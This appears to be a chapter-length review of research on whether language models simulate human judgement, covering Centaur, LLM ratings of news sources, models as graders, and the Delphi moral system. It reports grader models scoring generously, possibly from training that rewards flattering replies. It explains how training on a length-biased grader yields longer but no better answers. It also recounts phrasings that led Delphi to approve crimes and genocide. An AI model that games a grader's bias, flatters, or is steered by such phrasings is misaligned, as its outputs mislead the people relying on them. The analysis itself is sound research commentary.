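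Researchers also have to settle their procedure before they see the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that can affect a silicon sample: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and how it answers on a scale. Reversing the order of the options also changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers in the American survey, several times as many as changed when Chen and colleagues reran the same prompt. Someone who tries several set-ups and reports the one closest to the expected result is selecting on a noisy measure, as a laboratory does when it publishes only its best-scoring model.

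## Centaur: a model trained on ten million human choices

Language models estimated a population's survey answers fairly well but were bad at predicting what one person would say. Centaur is an attempt at the harder task. Given a record of one person's choices in a psychology experiment, it assigns a probability to each choice the person could make next. A team led by Marcel Binz at the research centre Helmholtz Munich built it as a step towards a single theory of human cognition. Critics object that it predicts behaviour without explaining it, and some doubt that it makes much use of the task descriptions it is given.

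### Experiments written out as text

Centaur was trained on a collection called Psych-101. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments in words, using data that was already public. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Each text gives the instructions and then one person's whole session, trial by trial. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records which key they pressed and how many points they won or lost. In others, they predict the weather from tarot cards, pick the odd one out of three objects, or choose between a guaranteed 3 points and an 80% chance of 4.

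The team built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left its parameters unchanged and added about 100 million new ones, or 0.15% of the original number. They trained the model on the records once and applied log-loss only to people's responses, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the text of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

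Psychologists already have cognitive models, which are short sets of equations that express an idea about how people do a task. For slot machines, a common one assumes that people keep an estimate V of what each machine pays and adjust it after every result:

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

If the estimate is 5, the machine pays 10 and α is 0.2, the new estimate is 6. The parameter α represents how fast a person learns. Further equations turn the estimates into probabilities of choosing each machine. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular tasks.

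### What a score of 0.51 means

One of these tasks is the two-step task. In the usual version, a player chooses one of two spaceships, which flies to one of two planets, and then asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Each spaceship has a different planet it usually flies to, but occasionally it flies to the other one. Suppose a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. A player who simply repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while a player who considers where each ship usually goes will take the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists use the task to see how much a person relies on each strategy.

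Binz and colleagues score each model by its average log-loss, which they call negative log-likelihood. Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns it back into a probability:

typical probability = e^(−average loss)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two choices a person made, its losses are 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51. This average corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6, which is the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.4 and is lower than their ordinary average of 0.65. On a version of the two-step task that was not in the training data, Centaur's loss was 0.51 and the cognitive model's was 0.61, so the typical probabilities they assigned to the actual choices were about 60% and 54%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

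Even a lead of six points adds up. Over 100 choices, the total difference in loss is about 10, so Centaur gives the whole sequence a probability about e^10, or 22,000, times as high. With thousands of choices to compare, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of what people do on this task is still hard to predict.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets. Another had three options, while the most similar experiment in Psych-101 had two. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. The team had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

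| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

The percentages in the table are typical probabilities calculated from the losses. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. It also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, although Binz and colleagues report that its lead over untuned Llama in one of the six could be due to chance.

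Some of the models Centaur was compared with were weak. The team's preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), gives the loss for each experiment. In the gardening task, people press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. The cognitive model's loss on this task was 0.91, worse than the 0.69 expected from a coin toss, while Llama's was 0.50 before any tuning. Beating that cognitive model is therefore little evidence of how good Centaur is.

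The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because of how the team fitted them. Each model had a single set of parameters for everyone, because the aim was to predict the choices of people whose data were not used in the fitting. If some players learn fast and others slowly, a shared α suits neither group. Centaur has fixed parameters too, but its input includes everything a player has done so far, so it can adjust its predictions to that player. Its advantage in prediction therefore comes partly from identifying what sort of person is playing.

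At least one of Centaur's best scores probably comes from how the records were written. In go/no-go experiments, people press a key when they see one colour and hold back when they see another. The preprint reports a loss of 0.0000 for Centaur on these experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a sample of the text, in which special brackets enclose each key press but not the words "press nothing". If Centaur's team scored only the bracketed responses, the opening bracket revealed the answer, because there was only one key to press.

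### Letting Centaur play

In the tests above, Centaur predicted each choice from the person's real choices up to that point, so a wrong prediction didn't affect later ones. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions itself, adding each of its choices to the text it used to make the next. This is harder because errors can build up.

They tried this on three tasks. On the horizon task, which involves two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. It also explored the less familiar machine about as often as people do, which many language models fail to do. On the two-step task, its sessions varied as people's do. Some looked like a player repeating whatever had been rewarded, some like a player planning ahead, and others like a mixture. This variety is notable because models in silicon samples often gave the same answer for nearly every simulated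 person.

In the last task, Centaur predicted how players in simple economic games would behave. It was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial players with matching statistics. People who did the same task had also found the artificial players harder to predict.

### Taking the instructions away

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which Centaur most outperformed the cognitive models and changed the text in three ways. In the first version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session. In the second, they deleted everything except the choices, leaving a list of keys. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, regardless of the rest of the text.

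Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it had no instructions and when it was told to choose J. With only past choices, it beat them on two. It did best on every task when it had the full text, so it was making some use of the missing material. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They give the example of multiple-choice reading tests in which "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer, so models trained on them learn to pick it even when it is wrong.

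The three versions do not support that conclusion equally well. Without its instructions, the gardening record still describes each tree's leaves and branches, which key the person pressed and how many points they would have earned by planting it. A careful reader could work out the task from a few such lines, and Centaur may have done so too.

The order to choose J has a different problem. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the record shows a person who often pressed other keys. A psychologist who watched somebody ignore an instruction 30 times would not expect them to obey it on the next trial. So even a system that understands the order perfectly can reasonably keep predicting other keys. The first few choices would be more informative, because the record would not yet show the person ignoring the order, but Liu and Ding report only averages over whole sessions.

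The version with only past choices is the most informative, because a list of keys doesn't describe the task. Even here, beating the cognitive models is a low standard on some tasks, and on the gardening task a coin toss would also have beaten them. Untuned Llama reading the full text is a better comparison. Centaur beat it on two of the four tasks, both without instructions and when told to choose J.

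In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested the effects of the task description and the history of choices separately. Centaur beat cognitive models even without the task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when it had no history of choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

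Binz and colleagues had found something similar. For two experiments, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score expected given how much people's answers to the same question vary. Centaur scored well above the ceiling, which was possible because the estimate ignores a person's earlier choices and Centaur had access to them. When the team had Centaur predict each answer without the earlier ones, its score fell to about half the ceiling and only matched the cognitive models. At least on those two experiments, its lead over the cognitive models depended on having the earlier answers.

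### How past choices can be enough

An invented example shows why earlier choices are so useful for predicting the next one. A player chooses between two slot machines, B and C, and B pays more. She presses B 70% of the time and repeats her previous press 80% of the time. Four programs predict her next press, each giving the best probabilities its information allows.

| Information the program uses | Average loss | Typical probability (%) |
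|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50 |
| B pays more, so she presses it 70% of the time | 0.61 | 54 |
| She repeats her last press 80% of the time | 0.50 | 61 |
| Both | 0.48 | 62 |

The third program has no information about points or payouts, yet it predicts her choices much better than the second, which includes the reason she prefers B. Using that reason along with her habit reduces the loss by only 0.02 compared with using the habit alone. A model can therefore get most of the available score from the habit, and do slightly better with the full text, as Centaur did.

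New cover stories would not expose the third program, because someone who tends to choose the same spaceship repeatedly probably also tends to choose the same carpet repeatedly. Swapping the payouts of the two machines would expose it only briefly. It would be wrong when the player first moved to the other machine, but would then predict that she stays there, and one such error would barely affect its average accuracy over a long session.

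Having the program play by itself would show that it ignores the payouts. It would press each machine about half the time and earn less than the player does. Centaur earned as many points as people on the horizon task, so it must have been using the payouts there and not just repeating its own choices. But Psych-101 includes the horizon task, so this result does not show how Centaur would play an unfamiliar game.

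The cognitive models for the two-step task and most of the slot-machine tasks also allow for habit, using a term for repeating the previous choice that has the same strength for everyone. If half the players usually repeat and half usually switch, this shared term averages out to zero, but Centaur can distinguish the two groups after a few trials. In at least three of the four tasks that Liu and Ding used, the cognitive models' published equations contain no term for repetition. Centaur's lead may be largest on those tasks partly because it could use repetition to predict choices and the cognitive models could not.

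A good prediction should take people's habits into account. But human-like judgement also responds to changes in a person's reasons, and a predictor can score well on average without doing so. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that Centaur judges as people do. A fairer test would keep the earlier choices the same, change only the payouts or the instructions, and compare the change in Centaur's predictions with the change in people's choices.

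### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur passed such a test, many cognitive scientists would deny that it explained anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that researchers in their field mainly want explanations. They also object that the model was not severely tested, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.

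Orr and colleagues trace the implausible behaviour to Centaur's lack of basic human limits. Most people can repeat back only about seven digits, for example, but a language model can look back at every digit in its text, which they compare to having an unlimited external memory. Centaur can learn from its training records that people forget, but nothing in its design makes it forget. Its errors may therefore stop resembling people's when a list is much longer than those in training. Similarly, some records include reaction times, and Centaur can write "381 ms" as the next piece of text, but this number is unrelated to how long its own computation took.

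Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty tracks people's reaction times. People usually respond more slowly when several options seem about equally good. A statistical model that used Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their times, compared with 77% for one that used the cognitive models' uncertainty. This is further evidence that Centaur can predict which choices people find difficult, though it does not show what makes them difficult.

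Orr and colleagues write that "Centaur isn't even wrong". They think a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, which rule out some kinds of behavior. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could presumably learn to predict such people if trained on their records. The equation for slot machines, by contrast, would be hard to defend if people ignored surprising rewards. Orr and colleagues also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly, since the fault could lie in the data, the training method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind.

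The two sides also disagree about what the finished model can do. Allen Newell, who called for unified theories of cognition in the 1970s, proposed 12 criteria for judging them. The preprint counts nine as met. Orr and colleagues say the trained model clearly meets only three, and warn that there is little independent evidence for one of those. Much of the difference comes from learning. Centaur can respond to new information in its text, which the preprint counts as learning from the environment. Orr and colleagues do not count it because the model's parameters no longer change.

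Brain scans have not settled the matter. Binz and colleagues used the numbers inside Centaur and Llama to predict brain activity in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and Centaur's numbers gave better predictions. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect Centaur's success at predicting choices, since people pressed the keys with their right hands. Orr and colleagues point out that the method fits a separate equation for each person and brain region. They think the result shows only that Centaur contains slightly more information about the task, not that it processes the information as a brain does.

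In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) see an ascription fallacy here, in which someone uses a theory about people to explain a machine's output because a person gives the same output. They gave other recent language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101, and report that some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. If so, the fit does not depend on anything that Centaur alone learned about human minds.

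This comparison is rough, however. It uses 300 decisions and estimates each model's probabilities by asking for the same decision 150 times, at a setting where the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. How often an answer appears is therefore a poor estimate of the probability the model assigned to it.

Da Pelo and colleagues also propose a score for how plausible a system is as a model of cognition:

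plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × match with human performance

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and structure measures how much the system uses the mechanisms described by a chosen theory. A system with none of those mechanisms gets about 0.01 for structure, so it cannot score much above 0.5, even if it does every task exactly as people do. Someone who thinks behaviour is what matters would reject these weights from the start. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that other weights can be legitimate and test some, but they hold that good performance should never make up for missing mechanisms. The score makes this position precise, but it doesn't give anyone who disagrees a reason to accept it.

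### A yardstick for theories

Binz and colleagues write that the next step is to translate Centaur into a theory, and they give an example of how the model could help. In one experiment, fewer than 100 participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The team first asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into equations and compared them with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

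AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices. A lower AIC is better. The suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule had missed something predictable in the choices.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In one of them, the first and fourth experts liked product A, while the second, third and fourth liked B. The rule counts two votes against three and favours B, but the participant chose A. The other cases were similar, with people preferring a product that had fewer votes but the support of a better expert. The team replaced the rule with a weighted mixture:

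score = σ × (ratings weighted by expert) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The expert weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, so A's weighted ratings total 1.125 and B's total 0.875. A scores higher overall if σ is above 0.8. The new model's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and anyone can read its assumptions about people from its equation. Centaur helped the researchers find where the earlier account failed, and they supplied the new explanation.

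This use of Centaur is much easier to defend than the claim that it models the mind. A theorist who knows how well choices can be predicted also knows how much a theory leaves out. But if Centaur's lead on some task comes from players' habits, a theorist who tries to close the gap will produce a better account of habits, which may not be what the experiment was about. This seems not to have happened in the example with the experts, because the final model uses only the ratings and still matches Centaur.

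Some critics accept part of this case. Liu and Ding say their results do not invalidate the general approach, and they recommend testing such models on unusual inputs. Bowers and colleagues consider Psych-101 a valuable resource. Orr and colleagues also praise it, and suggest developing Centaur for practical prediction, where it does not need to be a theory.

Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, and its participants come largely from rich Western countries. Binz and colleagues plan to extend it to language, social psychology and more economic games, and to add information about participants, such as their age and personality. This information should improve predictions, but it will also give a model more ways to predict a choice without using the task. The extended collection would be more useful for testing judgement if it included experiments in which similar people face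 the same situation with one relevant reason changed.

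## Rating news sources: the same verdict by another route

Centaur's developers trained it on records of people's choices. Ordinary language models have had no such training for most of the judgements people now ask of them, yet their verdicts often agree with those of experts. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) examined one such judgement, whether a news website is reliable. They suggest that models can reach the experts' verdicts without judging as people do.

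### Six models and the experts

The experts' verdicts came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists check, for example, whether a site corrects its mistakes and names its owner. They score each site from 0 to 100 (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). NewsGuard treats a site below 60 as untrustworthy (*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*, 2025).

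Loru and colleagues downloaded the home pages of 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. They gave the text of each page to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked whether the outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable" or giving examples.

The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), also has a middle category. The models often matched MBFC's low and high ratings more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about three-quarters of the middle group unreliable. These two models seem to have rejected sites in doubtful cases.

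Among sites NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this reflects the training text rather than political preferences in the models. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in that text, so a model that uses political vocabulary as a shortcut may mistake legitimate conservative journalism for a conspiracy site with similar language. But the comparison equalised only the number of sites in each group, not their NewsGuard scores. If reliable right-leaning sites tend to score closer to the cutoff of 60, they would be harder to classify whatever their politics.

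### Judging a site by its address

The most revealing test left out the home page and gave the models only the web address. Loru and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. If "reliable" is the class of interest, precision is the share of the sites a model calls reliable that really are, and recall is the share of the reliable sites that it finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

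Suppose a model calls 863 of the sites reliable and is right about 808 of them. Its precision is 808/863 = 0.94, its recall is 808/1,188 = 0.68, and its F1 is 0.79. A program that called every site reliable would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.68, so an F1 in the 0.70s is less impressive than it looks.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with only the address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77, so it gained almost nothing from the page.

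The most likely explanation is that the models had memorised what people had written about these outlets. They may even have memorised the experts' ratings, since MBFC publishes its own online. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) found that experts generally agree on which news sites are better, so a model that had memorised one organisation's list would also do well against another's because of contamination. An address can also contain clues, such as a partisan slogan. Adding the home page does not make a model judge by content, because the page usually shows the outlet's name.

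Reputation is less help with obscure outlets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models to rate sources, and the larger models often declined to rate lesser-known ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with experts', according to the summary in Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*

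Eldifrawi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, hiding the outlet's name and providing its articles. Their system uses Llama 3.3 to check each article for factual errors (using Google searches), bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high, giving more weight to recent articles. On 60 sites whose articles all appeared after Llama 3.3's release, the system matched MBFC 92% of the time. GPT-5.5, relying on information about the sites from its training, matched 56% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

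A model-based system can therefore match experts without knowing an outlet's reputation. But the gap between 92% and 56% exaggerates the value of reading. Only 30 of the 60 sites were new, and on the full set of 300 sites GPT-5.5 reached 59% even when it could read up to five articles from each. The winning system's final step was also trained on MBFC's ratings of other sites, which gave it information about MBFC's standards that GPT-5.5 was not given.

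### Fifty people follow the same steps

For their second experiment, Loru and colleagues designed a procedure that both people and models could follow. The rater chooses five of six criteria and ranks them, looks at a site's home page and up to two articles, scores the site from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and decides whether it is reliable. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking each did this for six Italian news sites. Several copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash split the steps between them. One ranked the criteria, two collected the pages, five scored one criterion each, and another gave the verdict.

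Nearly all people and nearly all runs of the system ranked factual accuracy first. The system also consistently ranked ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria. People rarely chose it, and those who did often put it last. They gave more weight than the system did to manipulative language and professional writing.

Both sides judged 27 of the sites. The system rejected every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also many that it considers reliable. The system also rejected 77% of the sites that people called reliable. People's verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's.

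Loru and colleagues conclude that models and people evaluate sources in different ways. They write that people probably put accuracy first because they understand the content and reason about it, while models rely on word associations and statistical patterns from training. They warn of "epistemia", "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification".

### Which human judgement?

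As with system C and the essay graders, raters who reach the same verdicts may be using different criteria, and their agreement may not last. An unreliable news site could add a page naming its owner or hire a good copy editor without making its reports any truer. The new page might win over a rater who looks for ownership details, and the copy editing might win over one who looks at the writing.

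Showing that models reach the same verdict by another route requires people who agree with the models' verdicts but use different criteria. Neither group in the study fits. NewsGuard's experts often agree with the models, but they did not take part in the second experiment. Loru and colleagues say that the system's emphasis on ownership resembles professional fact-checking, so the experts and the system seem to share that criterion. The lay participants used different criteria but reached different verdicts. "Human judgement" means the experts' verdicts in the first experiment and the lay participants' procedure in the second.

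The lay participants' poor results may partly be noise, since fifty people judging six sites each gives only about eight judgements for each of the 37 sites. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked two groups of Americans, each with nearly 1,000 people or more, how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. Rand, quoted by MIT Sloan, reported a correlation of 0.9 between lay people's and professionals' ratings. The correlation arose because neither group trusted the fake or hyperpartisan sites.

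Those people also relied largely on reputation. MIT News reports that they tended to distrust sources they did not know, which worked well because most people have never heard of most fake news sites. When the researchers left out ratings from people unfamiliar with a source, the fake and partisan sites scored almost as high as the mainstream ones. A model that rates a site by its address does something quite similar, so the address test doesn't distinguish models from people.

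Reputation can be the better guide, because it may summarise years of an outlet's work. Eldifrawi and colleagues had only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so their system rated the site highly credible. MBFC, which had considered far more of the site's output, rates its credibility low.

Loru and colleagues also mostly infer the difference in reasoning. The study measured which criteria the people and the model ranked highly, and both put accuracy first. Loru and colleagues interpret this as deliberation in people and word association in the model, but the ranking is the same evidence in both cases. It is also odd to credit the lay participants with careful analysis of the sites' accuracy when their verdicts agreed so little with NewsGuard's.

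The six models also listed keywords to explain their verdicts. For unreliable sites these included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and for reliable ones GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news". Loru and colleagues rightly treat these keywords as indirect evidence, since a model can list a word that had no effect on its verdict. The keywords that only summarised each page were much the same for both kinds of site, which suggests that the models did not judge by topic alone.

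Editing the articles is a better way to find out what affects a verdict. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four newer models whether articles were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called real entertainment stories fake more often than real hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such difference. Lai then had the entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news, keeping their claims. This changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently, so style cannot be the main cause. Lai's reading of a sample of the errors suggests that the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify and entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of journalism.

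Lai's four models made different errors on the same articles, so one should be careful about drawing conclusions about how LLMs in general judge sources from the models that Loru and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced all of those, and the second experiment used only one model.

### What epistemia refers to

If epistemia is an illusion of knowledge, the person who reads the model's verdict is presumably the one under it. Both experiments measured the models' answers and did not study readers, so they cannot show whether anyone mistakes a plausible verdict for one that has been checked.

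Later papers take the term in two directions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes epistemia to how generative systems are built. In this account, it arises whenever people use these systems to gain knowledge, because the systems have no internal means of verifying what they produce. Epistemia defined this way does not depend on how often the systems are wrong. That makes the claim much harder to test, since even perfect agreement with NewsGuard would not count against it. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) focuses more on readers, describing people who expect information to be immediate and fluent and who come to see comparing sources as avoidable effort.

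The second version is easier to investigate. Researchers could show people a model's verdict on a site, with or without a fluent explanation, and measure how often they then check it. That version also applies to systems that do verify claims, such as the one that searches for evidence on each article, because a reader can accept a well-founded verdict as passively as a baseless one.

### Models that grade other models

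Developers now use language models to grade many kinds of text, including other models' answers. A model can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. As with the news sites, the usual argument for relying on a model's grades is that they agree with people's.

Agreement can be high on narrow questions. Eldifrawi and colleagues compared their system's labels for individual articles with the majority verdict of three people. The correlation was 0.96 for misleading headlines, 0.89 for factual accuracy, 0.85 for propaganda and 0.82 for bias.

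Models do less well on broader questions of quality. Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, had three models grade 101 health messages that experts had already graded. Other language models had written the messages, which were about infections and drug-resistant microbes. The experts and models graded each message from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five qualities, including reliability and persuasiveness. The averages below are calculated from the published counts of each grade.

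| Grader | Average grade | Grades of 1 (%) | Grades of 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3.0 | 11.7 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 58 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 | 0 | 63 |

Overall, the models graded more generously than the experts. All three were far more generous about how much a message would help against drug resistance, but Claude and Gemini were stricter than the experts on the quality of the information. The experts disagreed among themselves, with a median agreement of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeated gradings by the same model agreed more closely, at 0.68 to 0.84, but a model can be consistently too generous.

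Di Pumpo and colleagues think the generosity may come from training on human preferences, which can reward agreeable and enthusiastic replies. GPT-4o's flattering update makes that plausible, but they did not test it. Models are also not always lenient. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick were too harsh on news sites, so a correction worked out for one task may make the grades worse on another.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose estimating the correction from a small set of human grades for the task at hand. They assume that each answer has a hidden score Z reflecting how much people like it, and that the model's score is

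model's score = β × Z + γ × X

where X is some feature of the answer, such as its length, and β and γ are constants. In an invented example, β is 1 and a grader adds half a point for every 100 words, so γ is 0.5. People give a 100-word answer a score of 2 and a 400-word answer a score of 1. The grader gives the first 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the second 1 + 2 = 3, so it prefers the answer that people like less. Once the human grades have revealed γ, anyone can subtract the bonus for length and recover the right order. Maia Polo and colleagues tried the method on six model graders and two collections of answers, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and report closer agreement with people on both.

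They point out that this method corrects a model only where it departs from human preferences. If people also favour long answers, removing all of the grader's preference for length would move its judgements further from theirs. The method therefore preserves people's bad habits, such as those of the tired essay graders.

### When the grade becomes the target

Developers can also make a model's grades the target when they train other models, by using those grades as the reward in place of software tests or a reward model's predictions.

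This kind of training favours answers that beat the average score, so a grader that adds a point to every answer does no harm. The same bias is harmful when someone uses the grades to decide which answers are good enough. For example, if a health agency published every message that scored at least 4 overall, a lenient grader would let through messages that the experts would hold back.

A bonus for length has the opposite pattern. It may change few decisions when the answers are all of similar length, but training will exploit it. In the invented example, adding 200 words raises the score by one point, as much as improving the answer by one point in people's ratings. Adding words is usually easier, so the answers will tend to get longer without getting better.

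Using several models as graders helps only if they make different mistakes. When Yang and Menczer had nine models rate news sources, the models agreed with each other much more than with the experts, which suggests that they shared many of their errors. A panel of such models would outvote an error made by only one of them but would confirm an error they all made. If a model trained on the panel's verdicts becomes a grader, it can pass those shared errors on to the next model.

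## Delphi and the attempt to learn moral judgement from examples

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, released Delphi, a system that answers moral questions such as whether it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call. People can check whether a news site names its owner, but they can't look up the answer to a question like this. Delphi's makers had trained it on a large collection of ordinary people's moral verdicts.

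### A textbook of 1.7 million verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues call the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank and describe it as a moral textbook for machines. They assembled it from existing datasets, and about 1.5 million of its 1.7 million entries come from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The rest come from short stories containing a moral and an immoral action, deliberately clear-cut cases, and social media posts that workers had marked as offensive or harmless.

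Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found that all the datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit, many of them from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied the verdicts. Where the datasets include demographic details, these workers were overwhelmingly white and American.

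The Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements, because software produced many of the entries by rewording others. For example, the software reversed the rule about feelings to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and added the reply "no, it is kind". One story about a man who hits a punchbag after failing a test appears as a statement and as a question, with and without his reasons, always with the verdict "It's fine".

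Delphi's makers took a Google language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it first on common-sense questions, then on the Norm Bank. When given a situation, Delphi classes it as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". When given a moral statement, it agrees or disagrees. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's answers with verdicts they had held back from training. They also asked three workers per item whether the wording of Delphi's reply was plausible, and took the majority view.

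| Measure | Delphi (%) | GPT-3 with 30 examples (%) | Always the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, three classes | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Situations, bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Statements, agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Replies about situations that workers accepted | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Replies about statements that workers accepted | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |

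Delphi misclassified about a fifth of the situations, but two-thirds of these errors confused "good" with "up to the individual". The 92.8% accuracy its makers usually quote appears to be the average of the last two rows, so it mainly measures how often small panels of workers approved of Delphi's replies.

### Reasons and phrases that resemble reasons

A high score on held-back verdicts could come from a shortcut, so Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that changed the context step by step. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night unless "you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi was right on 88.7% of these situations, and GPT-3 on 75.4% at best. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang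 and colleagues, 2025), reports that added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's. The changes agreed in both direction and size 74.5% of the time.

This is better evidence of judgement than the 92.8%, because the verdicts changed when the reasons did. But members of the public soon found that milder wording and poor justifications could change the verdicts too. According to a 2021 news report kept in the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained to Offer Moral Advice* repeats a notorious example: someone asked whether to commit genocide "if it makes everybody happy", and Delphi replied "you should".

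Some phrases had much the same effect on Delphi's judgements whatever came before them. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reports that adding "if I really want to" made Delphi condone all sorts of crimes, including murder. Adding "without apologizing" made it rude to walk through a door or sit in a chair. People described in the training data as not apologizing had presumably done something that called for an apology. Delphi seems to have learned to associate the phrase with rudeness, much as the language inference classifiers learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction.

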